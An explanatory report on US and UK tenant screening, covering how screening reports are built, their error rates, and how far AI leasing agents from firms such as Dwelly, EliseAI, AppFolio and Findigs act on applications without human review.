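# Autonomous AI Agents in Tenant Screening and Rental Decisions

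## How rental applicants are screened, and the difference between scoring and acting

Tenant screening is the checking a landlord does, or pays someone else to do, before agreeing to rent to an applicant. In the United States, the landlord usually buys a report from a screening company. The report draws on credit, eviction, criminal and identity records, and often includes a score or a recommendation to accept or decline. More than 122 million people in the country rent, and as many as 2,000 companies sell landlords about $1.3 billion of screening a year, according to *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), a study by TechEquity, an advocacy group that works on technology and housing.

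Someone still has to read a screening report and decide whether to accept the applicant. Software built on language models can now do part of that work, as well as related tasks such as answering an applicant's first message, requesting a missing payslip, and rejecting an application. US law gives rejected applicants some rights, including notice and a chance to correct errors, but these may not help much if the rejection arrives in minutes and someone else signs the lease within days.

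### One application, step by step

Ruth Keller, an invented applicant, is a home health aide with a seven-year-old son. She wants to rent a two-bedroom apartment for $1,400 a month. The owner has three rental units and pays a property manager to look after them. The manager runs the business on a vendor's software, which orders reports from a screening company. Ruth is therefore dealing with four parties, and she will probably speak to only one of them.

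The applicant first sends a message through a listing site, asking whether the apartment is still free and what income the owner expects. The manager's staff or the vendor's software replies. The manager can then show her the apartment in person, but software may be involved even at this stage, before she applies. The Markup (2024) reported on rentals where visitors had to submit to a face scan before seeing the apartment, and on consumer advocates' worry that such scans would exclude renters who cannot use them.

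Ruth applies by submitting her personal details, proof of income and references, consenting to background reports, and paying a $50 fee. The manager's software sends her details to the screening company, which assembles her file. Such files usually include credit and criminal history, checks on employment and income, and a record of past rent payments or evictions, according to *Rental Housing* (2025), a study by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The only negative item in Ruth's file is a five-year-old eviction case that the court dismissed. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing Update* (2025), which added tenants and landlords in Georgia and North Carolina to the original California survey, found that applicants with an eviction record were 84 percent more likely to be turned down than applicants without one.

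The decision formally belongs to the owner, or to the manager on the owner's behalf. The manager can accept Ruth, reject her, or ask for a larger deposit or a co-signer. If she is accepted, she pays a deposit and usually the first month's rent. In *Renters* (2025), a national survey by the listings company Zillow, 83 percent of people who had moved in the past year paid a deposit, typically about $800. Some 73 percent had to pay the first month up front, and 24 percent the last month as well. Then both sides sign the lease and the listing comes down. If Ruth is rejected and another applicant signs, correcting her file may help her with the next landlord but will not get her this apartment.

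Ruth may never learn which company screened her. In a TechEquity survey of about 2,200 tenants across the three states, 3 percent could name the company that had screened them. In California, 76 percent named their landlord or management company instead.

### The two statutes

The Fair Housing Act, part of the Civil Rights Act of 1968, forbids discrimination in renting, selling or financing homes on seven grounds: race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. Lawyers call the groups defined by these grounds protected classes. Familial status means, roughly, having children at home, so it covers Ruth. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Justice Department enforce the act.

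Discrimination can take two forms. Disparate treatment is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when the manager hears about Ruth's son, tells her the apartment is taken, and shows it to a childless couple that afternoon. Disparate impact can occur without that motive. Suppose the owner rejects everyone with an eviction filing, even a dismissed one. If Black applicants in the city have filings far more often than white applicants, and a dismissed filing does little to predict who will pay the rent, the rule harms Black applicants disproportionately without a good reason. Advocacy groups raised this concern with GAO about algorithms that recommend rejecting anyone with a criminal or eviction record. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the act in 2015, and courts assess them with a multi-stage test. HUD (2026) has proposed deleting its disparate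 impact regulation and leaving the question to judges, but the 2015 ruling would remain in force.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows a landlord to buy a screening report only for a permissible purpose, such as renting out a home, and requires the screening company to follow reasonable procedures to make the report as accurate as possible. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the act alongside the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Its guidance for landlords explains that a risk score or a recommendation counts as a consumer report, so the act still applies when a screening company sends a score instead of the records. A landlord takes "adverse action" by refusing an applicant or setting worse terms, such as a higher rent or a doubled deposit, based even in small part on a report. The landlord must then give the applicant a notice that names the screening company and explains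 the applicant's right to dispute errors and to get a free copy of the report if they ask for it within 60 days. The notice comes after the decision and may be given orally.

The notice must also state that the screening company did not make the decision and cannot give specific reasons for it. This requirement is based on the assumption that one firm describes the applicant and somebody else decides whether to rent to them.

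### Scoring and acting

A scoring tool computes a number or a recommendation from Ruth's file, and nothing happens to her until a person acts. An AI agent here means software, built on a language model, that chooses and carries out steps itself. It can read the file, ask Ruth for another bank statement, decide that the statement is not good enough, and write to tell her so.

Scoring and acting differ in who takes the next step, which has little to do with how sophisticated the software is. A crude rule that emails a refusal to everyone with a credit score under 600 has more power over Ruth than an elaborate statistical model that shows a manager a number. Most software fits into one of four levels of authority.

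| Level | What the software does with Ruth's application | Who takes the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Collects her records and passes them on | The manager, who reads them and decides |
| Recommends | Adds a score or the word "decline" | The manager, with the recommendation in view |
| Acts after approval | Drafts the refusal and holds it | The software, once the manager agrees |
| Acts alone | Sends the refusal and invites the next applicant | The software; the manager may find out later |

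Landlords already use tools at the first two levels. TechEquity studied the screening products that California landlords used most and found that Zillow's rental service passed on background reports without a proprietary score, while RentGrow, a service of the software company Yardi, put a letter grade at the top of its reports. In Britain, the surveyors' professional body, RICS, describes tools that show a risk score or traffic-light rating, which the landlord or manager interprets before deciding what to do.

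Vendors can also choose to stop short of the upper levels. Sipho Simela, who runs the screening firm Matrix Rental Solutions, told an industry panel in January 2026 that its AI processes bank statements, payslips and voucher documents, but that people make the final decision. HUD's *Industry Perspectives on Improving Rental Housing Access* (2026) records the remark. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but it shows that a firm can automate most of the work on an application and still leave refusals to a person.

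The levels apply to individual steps, so one product can operate at several levels. The manager's software might answer Ruth's first message and book her viewing on its own, but only recommend whether to accept her. Calling the whole product "human-supervised" or "autonomous" would hide who could have approved her application, which is what she most needs to know.

But the person on the second level may not be doing much. In the California survey, 37 percent of landlords told TechEquity that they followed the screening company's score or recommendation, and 60 percent said they reviewed it individually. However, 38 percent received only a score or only a recommendation, without the underlying records, so they had little to review it with. If Ruth's manager sees only the word "decline" and always follows it, the software makes the decision in practice, even though the manager formally makes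 it.

The objection is reasonable, but the survey supports only part of it. The question did not separate landlords who follow an "accept" from those who follow a "decline", so the results don't show what share of refusals were sent without review. The answers are also self-reported, and landlords have some reason to overstate how careful they are. Even a manager who nearly always follows the recommendation can make an exception when Ruth calls to explain that the court dismissed the case. Software that acts alone can do this only if someone has built in a way to make exceptions. The gap between recommending and acting is probably narrower than the table suggests, but still wide enough to matter to an applicant whose file is wrong.

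Small landlords seem slightly more likely to follow a screening recommendation without further review. Across the three states, 38.9 percent of those with one to four units did so, compared with 33.5 percent of the rest. The gap was about seven percentage points in California, two and a half in Georgia and half a point in North Carolina. TechEquity somewhat overstates the pattern by calling it uniform. Only 100 landlords were surveyed in each of Georgia and North Carolina, so the small gaps there could easily be chance.

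Rent-setting software, which advises owners on what rent to charge and is the subject of the RealPage antitrust cases, is a different matter.

### How common screening is, and what applicants pay

There seems to be no good count of how many US landlords use automated screening. The National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for low-income consumers, says they "almost always" use some form of it. A figure of 90 percent also circulates, but it deserves some suspicion. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening* says 90 percent of landlords require screening, citing a 2017 survey by TransUnion, which sells screening. TechEquity says "up to 90%" of landlords now rely on AI-powered reports, citing a 2020 news article. These are different claims, and both rely on evidence several years older than the AI now in use.

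The newest figure is lower. Avail (2026), which sells software to independent landlords, surveyed 4,055 of them and found that 65.2 percent used digital tools for tenant screening. Nearly three quarters had between one and four units, so the result describes small landlords, not large companies. Avail also has a commercial interest in the findings. Still, the survey suggests that many small landlords screen applicants in other ways or not at all.

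TechEquity is the usual source for how many landlords receive screening reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation. Its 2024 study put the share in California at almost two thirds, and the groups in its breakdown add up to about 66 percent. Its 2025 update revised the California figure to 57.5 percent without explaining the change. The share receiving predictions of an applicant's future behavior, such as paying late or damaging the property, also fell from 20 percent to 16. With 65 percent in Georgia and 63 percent in North Carolina, the three-state total is 60 percent of 600 landlords. The data support little more than a rough estimate of 60 percent across these three states, and TechEquity cautions that the Georgia and North Carolina samples are modest.

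Property managers are also using AI more in the rest of their work. The share using AI tools rose from 21 percent in late 2023 to 45 percent in mid-2025, according to BSM's *AI on the Rise* (2025), a trade-press account of a study by the managers' institute IREM and the software vendor AppFolio. *From Curiosity to Capability* (Bajomo, 2026) draws together research by the National Apartment Association, a landlords' trade body, and finds the greatest effect in marketing, leasing and messages to residents. Some operators still report using no AI. None of these figures measures how many landlords let software send refusals.

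Applicants pay for much of this screening. In the Zillow survey, which ran from March to July 2025, 73 percent of recent renters had paid an application fee, down from a peak of 84 percent in 2023. The median amount paid was $50 across all recent renters and $75 among those who paid anything. Zillow does not state whether these amounts cover one application or a whole search. HUD puts the average fee for a single unit at $50 and compares it with the $35 that Zillow charges for an application a renter can reuse for 30 days with participating landlords.

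Over the whole search, the typical white renter spent $50 on fees, the typical Black renter $70, the typical Asian renter $95 and the typical Latino renter $100. These differences are probably partly due to how many applications renters submitted. The median renter submitted two, but 19 percent of Black renters and 16 percent of Latino renters submitted five or more, compared with 8 percent of white renters. At $50 each, five applications cost $250, before any deposit.

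## How screening reports and scores are made, and where they go wrong

Some or all of Ruth's $50 fee will probably pay for a screening report. The Markup reported in 2020 that software often puts these reports together in seconds. The screening company obtains records, works out which are about Ruth, drops those the owner does not care about, and turns the rest into a score or a recommendation. Mistakes can enter at every step and get harder to see as the process goes on.

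### Obtaining the records

Credit history comes from the credit bureaus, and eviction and criminal records come from the courts. Screening companies or their suppliers buy the court records or scrape them, using software to copy them in bulk from court websites. The court data tend to be less accurate. One seller of screening reports says in its *Report Accuracy Policy* that credit reports are generally the most accurate because they carry Social Security numbers, birth dates and addresses. Criminal and eviction records come from many local courts with different formats, and clerks often enter them by hand. The seller has an interest in blaming the courts for its errors, but admitting that some of its data are less accurate is unlikely to help its sales.

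Another problem with eviction records is that they become public when a landlord files a case, before any judge has looked at it. Landlords file about 3.6 million cases a year, according to the law review article *Dismantling the “Scarlet E”* (Benfer, 2026). Some file to collect late rent and have no intention of evicting anyone. Landlords often name everyone in the household in the filing, including children. Some tenants with eviction records were lawfully withholding rent because of poor living conditions, according to Shelterforce's *Tenant Screening Companies Profit from Eviction Records, Driving Housing Insecurity* (2022).

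Many filings never lead to an eviction. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, about two in three filings from 2000 to 2016 ended in an eviction order, and only about one in four ended with the sheriff removing the tenant. *The “Scarlet E”* (Liao, Ortuzar and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures and notes that screening reports typically show a filing whatever its outcome. Federal law keeps most negative entries out of reports after seven years, but Ruth's dismissed case is five years old, so the screening company can still report it.

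Many legislatures have responded by letting courts seal eviction records, which removes them from public view. Twenty states and the District of Columbia have such laws, eighteen of them active in September 2025, according to Benfer (2026) in *The Scarlet E*, an article for the Eviction Lab, a research group at Princeton. Whether sealing works seems to depend almost entirely on when it happens. An Illinois law of May 2021 sealed pandemic-era eviction cases, including some that had been public for up to 14 months. Liao and colleagues obtained the sealed files from the court and looked for the same case numbers in the database of a company that compiles Illinois court records. The database contained more than 96 percent of the cases sealed after they had become public, but 0.4 percent of those sealed on the day of filing during the study's main period. The researchers checked a supplier's database,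 not the reports that landlords received, so the result shows which records were available to sell. Still, it suggests that a tenant who wins a sealing order months after the filing may gain very little from it. According to Benfer, only California and Colorado seal cases from the start.

Screening records also leave out most on-time rent payments. In November 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported industry estimates that the consumer reporting system held rent payment history for only 1.7 to 2.3 percent of US renters. The share has probably grown since. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City cites a survey by TransUnion, itself a credit bureau, that put the share of renters whose payments reach the bureaus at 13 percent for 2025. GlobeSt's *TransUnion Finds Rising Demand for Rent Payment Reporting as Scores Improve* (2025) reports 11 percent for 2024. Even at 13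 percent, most renters can pay on time for years without those payments reaching a screening report. If Ruth has paid every month since the court dismissed her case, her file probably shows the case but not the payments.

### Matching records to a person

Court records often have no Social Security number, so the screening company has to decide whether the defendant is the applicant from a name and sometimes a birth date or address. Strict matching misses people who changed their name at marriage or whose name a clerk misspelled. Looser matching finds them but also returns other people's records. Rentec Direct, in *Understanding Eviction Reports*, tells its landlord customers that results may include "similar" matches as well as exact ones, and that the similar matches sometimes bring in other people's criminal records.

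Some companies have matched much more loosely than that. The CFPB's *Consumer Snapshot* (2022) describes matching on first and last name alone, and "wildcard" searches that return everyone whose name shares a few letters with the applicant's. A surname search is more likely to return the wrong person for Hispanic, Asian and Black applicants, because surnames vary less in these groups than among white Americans.

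The result is usually called a mixed file, a report that combines the records of two people. One renter told the CFPB that a report contained a twin brother's address in Georgia, where the renter had never lived, and perhaps the brother's criminal record too. Benfer describes Randy Dillard Jr., who applied for his first New York apartment about a decade ago and received only rejections. Fifteen years earlier, his father's ceiling had collapsed, the housing authority had stopped paying the rent, and the landlord had filed for eviction instead of making repairs. Screening companies matched the son to that filing. The younger Dillard moved in with relatives who had a different surname.

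The two kinds of error harm different people. A screening company that misses a real record may leave its customer, the landlord, with an unpaid bill. If it reports a false one, the applicant loses the apartment and the landlord may never find out about the mistake. The CFPB observed that screening companies seem inclined to include negative information even when it might be wrong, which is to be expected when the landlord is the customer.

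### A worked example of false matches

Suppose 1,000 people apply for apartments and 50 of them have a record that would disqualify them under the landlord's rules. Suppose also that matching finds 95 percent of those 50 and wrongly attaches a disqualifying record to 2 percent of the other 950.

| | Has a disqualifying record | Has none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 47.5 | 19 | 66.5 |
| Not flagged | 2.5 | 931 | 933.5 |
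| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The matching is correct for nearly 98 percent of all applicants, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure. But of the about 66 people flagged, 19, or some 29 percent, have no record. Errors make up such a large share of the flags because many more applicants lack a record than have one, so wrongly flagging even a small percentage of them affects a lot of people.

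Let *p* be the share of applicants with a disqualifying record, *s* the share of those applicants that matching finds, and *f* the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are wrong is then *f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*). If only 10 applicants in 1,000 have a record, the same software, with *f* at 2 percent, produces flags that are wrong about two thirds of the time. If 50 applicants in 1,000 have a record and the company cuts *f* from 2 percent to half a percent, the share of wrong flags falls to about 9 percent. Better matching therefore helps applicants a great deal, even where it barely changes overall accuracy.

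These are only the cases of mistaken identity. If the disqualifying record is an eviction filing, and a third of filings never lead to an eviction order, as in Cook County, then about 16 of the 47.5 correctly matched applicants have a filing but no order, like Ruth. Together with the 19 applicants matched to someone else's record, they make up just over half of those flagged.

### Filtering and scoring

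The landlord or the software's default settings supply the criteria, such as a minimum credit score, no felony convictions and no evictions in the past seven years. Software then compares the matched records with these rules. Ruth's application could depend on how someone defined "eviction". She passes if it means a judgment but fails if it means any filing.

Filters also depend on how someone labeled the record. Renters complained to the CFPB about misdemeanors that appeared as felonies, and about charges and eviction cases listed without their outcome. They also reported dates that made old arrests look recent, expunged convictions, and duplicate entries. If one case arrives from two suppliers, it can look like two cases, and a rule that forgives a single lapse no longer helps the renter.

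Even correctly labeled records can end up in categories too broad to be useful. *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* (Karpinski, 2025) gives the example of CrimSAFE, a filter that grouped certain traffic accidents with vandalism.

Each item left in the file raises or lowers a single score, which the manager sees. Karpinski describes an experiment in which Wonyoung So showed landlords simulated screening reports. The landlords relied mainly on the score, even when the records included an important fact, such as a court's dismissal of an eviction case. A manager who sees that Ruth's case was dismissed may therefore still reject her if her score is poor.

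### How often reports are wrong

There seems to be no good estimate of what share of tenant screening reports contain a serious error. The figures in circulation measure other things.

The best-known complaint figures come from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Between January 2019 and September 2022, it received about 26,700 complaints related to tenant screening, of which about 17,240 concerned incorrect information. It found many of the tenant screening complaints by searching for words such as "rent" and "evict", and it also drew on interviews and focus groups with 44 renters. The CFPB warned that none of this shows how frequent the problems are. Nobody knows how many reports went out in that period, and most people with a wrong report probably never complained to a federal agency. The hundreds of federal lawsuits over mismatched records that the Leadership Conference mentions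 don't show how frequent the problems are either.

Court records are easier to check in bulk. *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (Porton, Gromis and Desmond, 2021) examined more than 3.6 million eviction records from 12 states and found that, on average, 22 percent were ambiguous about how the case ended or falsely represented the tenant's history. That figure covers the court records themselves, before a screening company catches some of the errors through careful checking or adds its own by carelessly matching records to the wrong people.

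The most direct test of finished background checks covers criminal records only. *The Problem with Criminal Records* (Lageson and Stewart, 2024) compared the official state records of 101 people in New Jersey with two private background checks, one from a federally regulated company and one from an unregulated data provider. Sixty percent of the regulated checks and 50 percent of the unregulated ones had at least one false positive, such as a charge the person never faced. About 90 percent of participants also had at least one real charge missing. Stewart blamed the errors partly on matching by name and birth date instead of by a unique identifier such as fingerprints, HR Dive reported.

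The 60 percent rate of false criminal records can't be generalized to all rental applicants, because the sample was small and came from one state. Nearly everyone in it must also have had a real record, since a check can only omit charges that exist, and people with several real charges give the software more chances to get one wrong. It is more worrying that regulated checks did no better than unregulated ones, though with only 101 people, the ten-point gap between them may be due to chance.

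Federal attention has declined since these findings. In 2021 the CFPB issued an opinion that matching on names alone does not meet the legal standard for accuracy, and in 2024 it issued another on background screening. Benfer records that the agency withdrew the 2024 opinion, along with other guidance, in May 2025. The Fair Credit Reporting Act still requires reasonable procedures for accuracy, but companies have less official guidance on what that means.

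### The case for screening

Landlords have reason to fear unpaid rent and evictions. *Nonpayment and Eviction in the Rental Housing Market* (Humphries, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) uses the payment ledgers of landlords in high-eviction neighborhoods in several US cities. Its evidence is independent, unlike the loss figures that screening vendors publish. Half of the tenants missed rent in at least one month. Tenants without a subsidy paid 86 percent of the rent they owed, a worse loss rate than lenders typically see on credit cards or mortgages. The study estimates that filing an eviction costs a landlord the equivalent of two to three months' rent, counting legal fees and hassle, and that the apartment then stands empty for two months on average.

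For the $1,400 apartment Ruth wants, that comes to $5,600 to $7,000, on top of the rent already missed. The landlord owns three units, so one tenant who stops paying removes a third of the rental income. A report that costs the applicant $50 and the owner nothing seems worthwhile if it prevents even a few such cases. But these were unusually difficult markets, and most landlords probably lose less.

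Landlords also screen to catch fraud. An applicant can forge a payslip or use someone else's identity, and a manager looking at a PDF may not notice. Checks on identity, income and employment address this problem directly. Fraud is not much of a reason to include the rest of a screening report, since an old eviction filing does not show whether a payslip is genuine.

Supporters also argue that screening makes decisions more consistent. A manager who goes by impressions may forgive one applicant's late payments and not another's, and race can influence which. Johnson, writing as a senior research official at HUD, explains in *Tenant Screening With Criminal Background Checks* (2022) that researchers designed risk assessment tools partly to reduce such bias. These tools only reduce bias if landlords use them on everyone, and Johnson cites tests in which landlords mentioned credit and criminal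 checks selectively to Black testers. Consistent screening also repeats any mistake in its rules, so if a rule counts dismissed cases, Ruth will fail it at every building that uses it.

### What the records predict

Landlords have reason to want a forecast of renters' behavior because their losses can be large, but the CFPB wrote in 2022 that screening reports' ability to predict that behavior "remains unproven". The evidence differs by type of record.

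According to Karpinski, the National Consumer Law Center looked in 2023 for evidence that credit reports and scores accurately predict a successful tenancy, and found none. This doesn't show that they fail to predict it. Credit scores predict whether people repay loans, and they probably contain some information about whether people pay rent, since someone who has missed three card payments is probably short of cash. Vendors have the data to settle the question, but little reason to publish results showing that the reports and scores predict poorly.

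In *How Student Loan Stress Is Reshaping the Rental Market*, TransUnion partly agrees with the critics, telling landlords that traditional credit scores can miss eviction risk and rental payment behavior. It says this to promote screening models built for renting, although a credit bureau also has some reason not to criticize credit scores. There seems to be no public, independent test of whether the rental models do better. The case for credit scores is weaker still for tenants with housing vouchers. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) argued in January 2026 that checking their credit is illogical because the government pays most of the rent. These tenants still owe a share, but a much smaller one.

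Eviction filings are harder to judge. In the ledgers that Humphries and colleagues studied, landlords usually waited through two or three months of missed rent before filing. The researchers estimate that 85 percent of evicted tenants would have missed at least three of the next twelve months' rent had they stayed, so an eviction in those markets usually meant that the tenant could not keep paying. This is the best evidence for taking eviction records seriously, but it is much less persuasive when a landlord files every time the rent is a week late. It also covers only the following year in the same apartment, while a new landlord wants to know about a different apartment, often several years later. Tenants can also catch up, as 39 percent of those who fell one month behind later did. The ledgers do not show whether someone with a five-year-old dismissed filing will pay the next landlord.

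At least one study has directly examined whether criminal records predict housing outcomes. Warren (2019), in *Success in Housing*, followed 10,509 households in housing run by four nonprofit landlords, mostly around Minneapolis and St. Paul, between 2010 and 2017. A negative outcome mainly meant a lease violation, leaving without notice or not paying the rent. After adjusting for age, income, household type and other factors, Warren found no significant link between 11 of 15 types of offense and a negative outcome. Among the other four, major drug offenses added 9 percentage points to the risk, property offenses 6, assault 5 and fraud 4, though the drug and assault results were statistically borderline. Misdemeanors more than two years old and felonies more than five years old had no significant effect.

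Households with a major drug conviction had a 26 percent chance of a negative outcome, compared with 17 percent for comparable households without a record. If a landlord refuses 100 households with such a conviction, 74 of them would have been fine, and 17 of the other 26 would have had a negative outcome even without the conviction. Household type made a bigger difference than any offense. One adult living with a child, like Ruth, was about 15 percentage points less likely to have a negative outcome than a single adult under 65 with no children.

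Warren could not adjust for employment, addiction or earlier housing history, which probably makes criminal records look more harmful than they are. For that reason, Warren has most confidence in the findings of no effect. That seems reasonable, but the study may also understate the effect of records, because landlords had already accepted every household in it and may have admitted people with records only when the rest of the application was strong. Some offenses were also too rare to judge. "Other violent offenses" added about 4 points, much like fraud, but too few households had one for the result to be significant. Many of the buildings also offered support services, so the findings may not apply to ordinary private rentals, as Wilder Research acknowledges about its own study in *Criminal Background's Impact on Housing Success*.

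Landlords often check criminal records because they worry about the safety of other tenants, which is a different outcome from a broken lease. Johnson wrote in 2022 that landlords had no validated tool for predicting that risk. Criminal courts do have validated tools for predicting rearrest, and their results give some idea of how hard the task is. In one Florida county, police rearrested 12.5 percent of the people whom such a tool had classed as high risk for a violent offense while awaiting trial.

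The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy group, recommends in *AI in the Racial Wealth Gap* that landlords use bank account transactions instead of minimum credit scores, and that they ask applicants for the judgment when a report shows an eviction filing. This would clearly be better for Ruth, because her bank statements would show that she paid rent each month and the judgment would show that she was never evicted. Bank data also show more directly whether she can pay $1,400 a month, which is what the owner wants to know. But a vendor could turn the data into another opaque score, and landlords would have no reason to trust it more than the old one until someone tested it against actual rent payments.

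## What AI agents do in letting a home

Most of the work in letting a home is correspondence, from the first enquiry to the message telling an applicant the result. AI agents now do much of this for some firms, and even routine messages can affect who gets the home.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn one into an agent, a vendor connects it to ordinary software that can act on that text, for example by sending an email or booking a calendar slot. Developers call these abilities tools.

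Suppose Ruth emails a bank statement. The software gives the model her message, the earlier conversation, the details of the apartment, the manager's instructions and a list of tools. The model picks a next step, such as extracting the deposits from the statement, and writes a request to the matching tool. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model picks another step. It might order a screening report, take a payment, ask Ruth for a missing page, or hand the file to the manager with a short summary. If it asks Ruth for something, it waits until she replies or a timer runs out, then continues.

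The manager can limit the agent through instructions or permissions. An instruction is text, such as "never reject anyone without approval", which the model may misread or fail to follow. Permissions are much more reliable because ordinary software enforces them, for example by holding back a rejection email until a person clicks a button.

Leasing Performer, an agent from the software vendor AppFolio, runs this loop over the phone. When a renter calls, it opens a record for them, notes when they want to move and which unit they like, checks the property's calendar, and books a tour. It then texts a confirmation, saves a transcript and summary for the staff, and tags the renter as "Scheduled", which triggers follow-up messages. Heins (2026) reports in *AppFolio Realm-X Leasing Performer* that one landlord, Newbury Living, cut the average time from first call to booked tour to 2.5 minutes,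 and that the agent now accounts for 57 percent of the landlord's completed showings. Heins works in marketing at AppFolio and presumably picked a customer with good results, but the steps are simple enough that the account is believable.

### Dwelly's letting agent

The most detailed public account of an agent working past the booking stage comes from Britain. Dwelly buys traditional letting agencies, which find tenants and manage homes for landlords, and runs them on its own software. It raised $170 million in July 2026 to buy more of them (Dina, 2026, *Dwelly raises $170M to turn UK lettings agencies into software*). By November it had 20 agencies and more than 17,000 properties (Constantin, 2026, *‘Autonomy is earned’*, The Next Web). These November figures come from the company and its co-founder Dan Lifshits.

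One of Dwelly's workflows starts once good applications have come in for a home. The agent decides when they are strong enough to send to the landlord, reads the landlord's reply and tells each applicant the outcome. It asks the chosen applicant for a holding deposit, which reserves the home, and sends a reminder if the money has not arrived within 12 hours. The old system always moved on to another applicant after 48 hours without payment. The agent instead considers whether the applicant still seems interested, since someone who is away may just be slow to pay. A member of staff must confirm any step that seriously affects someone, such as dropping an applicant.

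People also do most of the choosing between applicants. The system selects which applications go to the landlord about 20 percent of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the AI runs the whole workflow "end to end", because that workflow includes judging when applications are strong enough to send. Perhaps people usually choose the applications and the agent decides when to send them, or the full workflow covers only a minority of lettings.

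The agent's selection matters because Dwelly's properties receive around ten verified offers within three days, according to the trade site PropTechBuzz. If the agent sends the landlord three of them, the other seven applicants have probably lost the home without the landlord considering them. Dwelly has a person confirm when it moves on from an applicant, but it is unclear whether this includes leaving an application out of the batch. If it doesn't, an agent could in effect reject seven people without anyone confirming it.

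Lifshits told Constantin that "autonomy is earned", meaning that people keep a task until the AI consistently makes better decisions than they do. This is a sensible rule for chasing deposits, because Dwelly can see whether the applicant paid. It is harder to apply to choosing tenants, because Dwelly can learn whether the accepted applicant pays the rent, but nobody finds out how the rejected ones would have done. The agency also works for the landlord, so "better" may mean a faster letting or a safer tenant, which is not the same as treating applicants fairly.

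Dwelly also leaves relationships with landlords to its staff. Other British agents seem to divide the work similarly. *Letting agents identify tasks requiring human expertise over AI* (Loc, 2026) describes a Propoly survey in which lettings professionals identified five areas that still need human expertise, including relationships, disputes and complex situations. A busy agency might not see a rejected application as any of these, especially if the applicant doesn't complain.

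### Does a one-click approval count as automation?

Dwelly estimated in September 2026 that its agents complete about 55 percent of the steps in a letting without human involvement. Before April, every step needed a person, and each letting took at least 28 manual "touches" between agreeing a price with the landlord and the tenant moving in. That number has reportedly fallen to 13, and Dwelly is aiming for five.

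However, the system still flags about 25 items per letting to a person. Almost half of them are one-click approvals, which Dwelly leaves out to reach its count of 13 touches. If every click counts as a touch, the number has only fallen from 28 to 25, about 11 percent.

The 55 percent figure may leave them out too. If 13 of the original 28 touches remain, 15 have gone, or 54 percent. This is close enough to 55 to suggest that Dwelly counts a step as automated when a person only has to click "approve". That would contradict the claim of no human involvement.

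The same figure may also come from counting "steps" that are smaller than "touches", if a person used to complete several steps in one touch. If a letting has about 56 steps and 25 of them still go to a person, the agents complete the other 31 alone, which is also 55 percent. The published figures don't show which calculation is right, and the estimate dates from September, while the 25 items describe November.

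Applicants have a lot at stake in which steps staff can approve with one click. An employee who quickly clicks through a dozen approvals has little more say in the decisions than a manager who always follows a score. Constantin doesn't report whether Dwelly's staff read the file before they agree to drop an applicant.

### The large American products

The big US products do much the same work on enquiries and viewings, but their makers describe less involvement in choosing tenants.

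EliseAI, a New York company, launched an agent called Apollo in September 2026, which landlords' staff use by typing or speaking a request. According to Commercial Observer's *Proptech Unicorn EliseAI Launches AI Agent Apollo*, it can perform any task on the company's platform, such as messaging everyone who toured a building the day before. EliseAI says Apollo has the same permissions as the person using it. So if Ruth's manager can decline applications on the platform, Apollo can presumably do so when asked. A person still has to make the request, but a badly worded one could affect dozens of applicants at once.

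EliseAI also supplies the agent that answers renters' questions inside Zillow listings. EliseAI and Zillow found that renters who used the agent were 43 percent more likely to apply than those who did not (EliseAI, 2026). Renters who already like an apartment are more likely to ask about it, so this doesn't show that the agent persuaded anyone to apply.

AppFolio's agent answers emails, texts and calls, books tours, and suggests other units when the one a renter wants is taken. In June 2026, AppFolio (2026) announced a connection that lets property managers run multi-step tasks through Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with human supervision "across agentic actions". In the announcement, AppFolio does not explain what that supervision involves or list approving or rejecting applicants among the agent's tasks.

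RealPage, another large supplier, has a leasing agent that quotes prices, books tours and passes the conversation to a person when needed. More than 175 property management customers use it, according to Coverager's *RealPage launches Lumina AI suite*. RealPage lists help with applications and screening as "coming soon". The agent also alerts RealPage's other agents when a renter is ready to proceed and flags the renter's "financial readiness" to one of them. "Financial readiness" could mean that the renter has paid a fee or that their income looks high enough, and the agent would be screening only if it checked income.

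The evidence on Yardi is more limited. Sacra's *Procurement Gravity Favors Native AI* describes Yardi's Chat IQ as an assistant that answers renters by chat, text, email and voice, using the prices, policies and past conversations already in Yardi's system. Sacra also says that Entrata, a Yardi competitor, has more than 100 agents built into its software.

Entrata has taken the clearest public position on refusals. Its *Don't Let AI Make Your Leasing Decisions* (2026) argues that a qualified person should review the data and assess the applicant individually before any adverse action. Yet the same article promotes ResidentVerify, Entrata's screening product, which uniformly applies the landlord's conditions for approval, conditional approval or denial. Entrata's staff check serious flags, such as an eviction record, for accuracy. They might confirm that the dismissed case in Ruth's file is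 hers, but they would not necessarily ask whether it should count against her. Someone at the landlord's office is supposed to decide that, but they have already seen the software's result.

| Product | What it does without a person | What its maker reserves for people |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Carries out a request once a user has made it, including bulk messages | Anything the user lacks permission to do |
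| Leasing Performer | Answers renters, books tours, suggests other units | Giving tours and closing leases |
| RealPage's leasing agent | Answers renters, quotes prices, books tours, alerts other agents | Conversations that need a person |
| Chat IQ | Answers renters by chat, text, email and voice | Unclear |
| ResidentVerify | Applies the landlord's rules for approving and denying | Review before any adverse action |

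These companies have reason to be vague, because they want to sell automation while reassuring landlords' lawyers that humans oversee it. Phrases such as "human supervision" and "human oversight" mean very little unless the company also explains which actions wait for approval.

### Software that refuses applicants by itself

At least one company, Findigs, advertises what Entrata warns against. It sells US landlords a system that decides every application by approving it, approving it with conditions such as a higher deposit, or declining it. In *An automatic yes or no*, Findigs promises "No manual review, ever" and a median decision time of 3.4 hours. It says its customers operate more than 500,000 rental units, though this doesn't show how many applications it decides.

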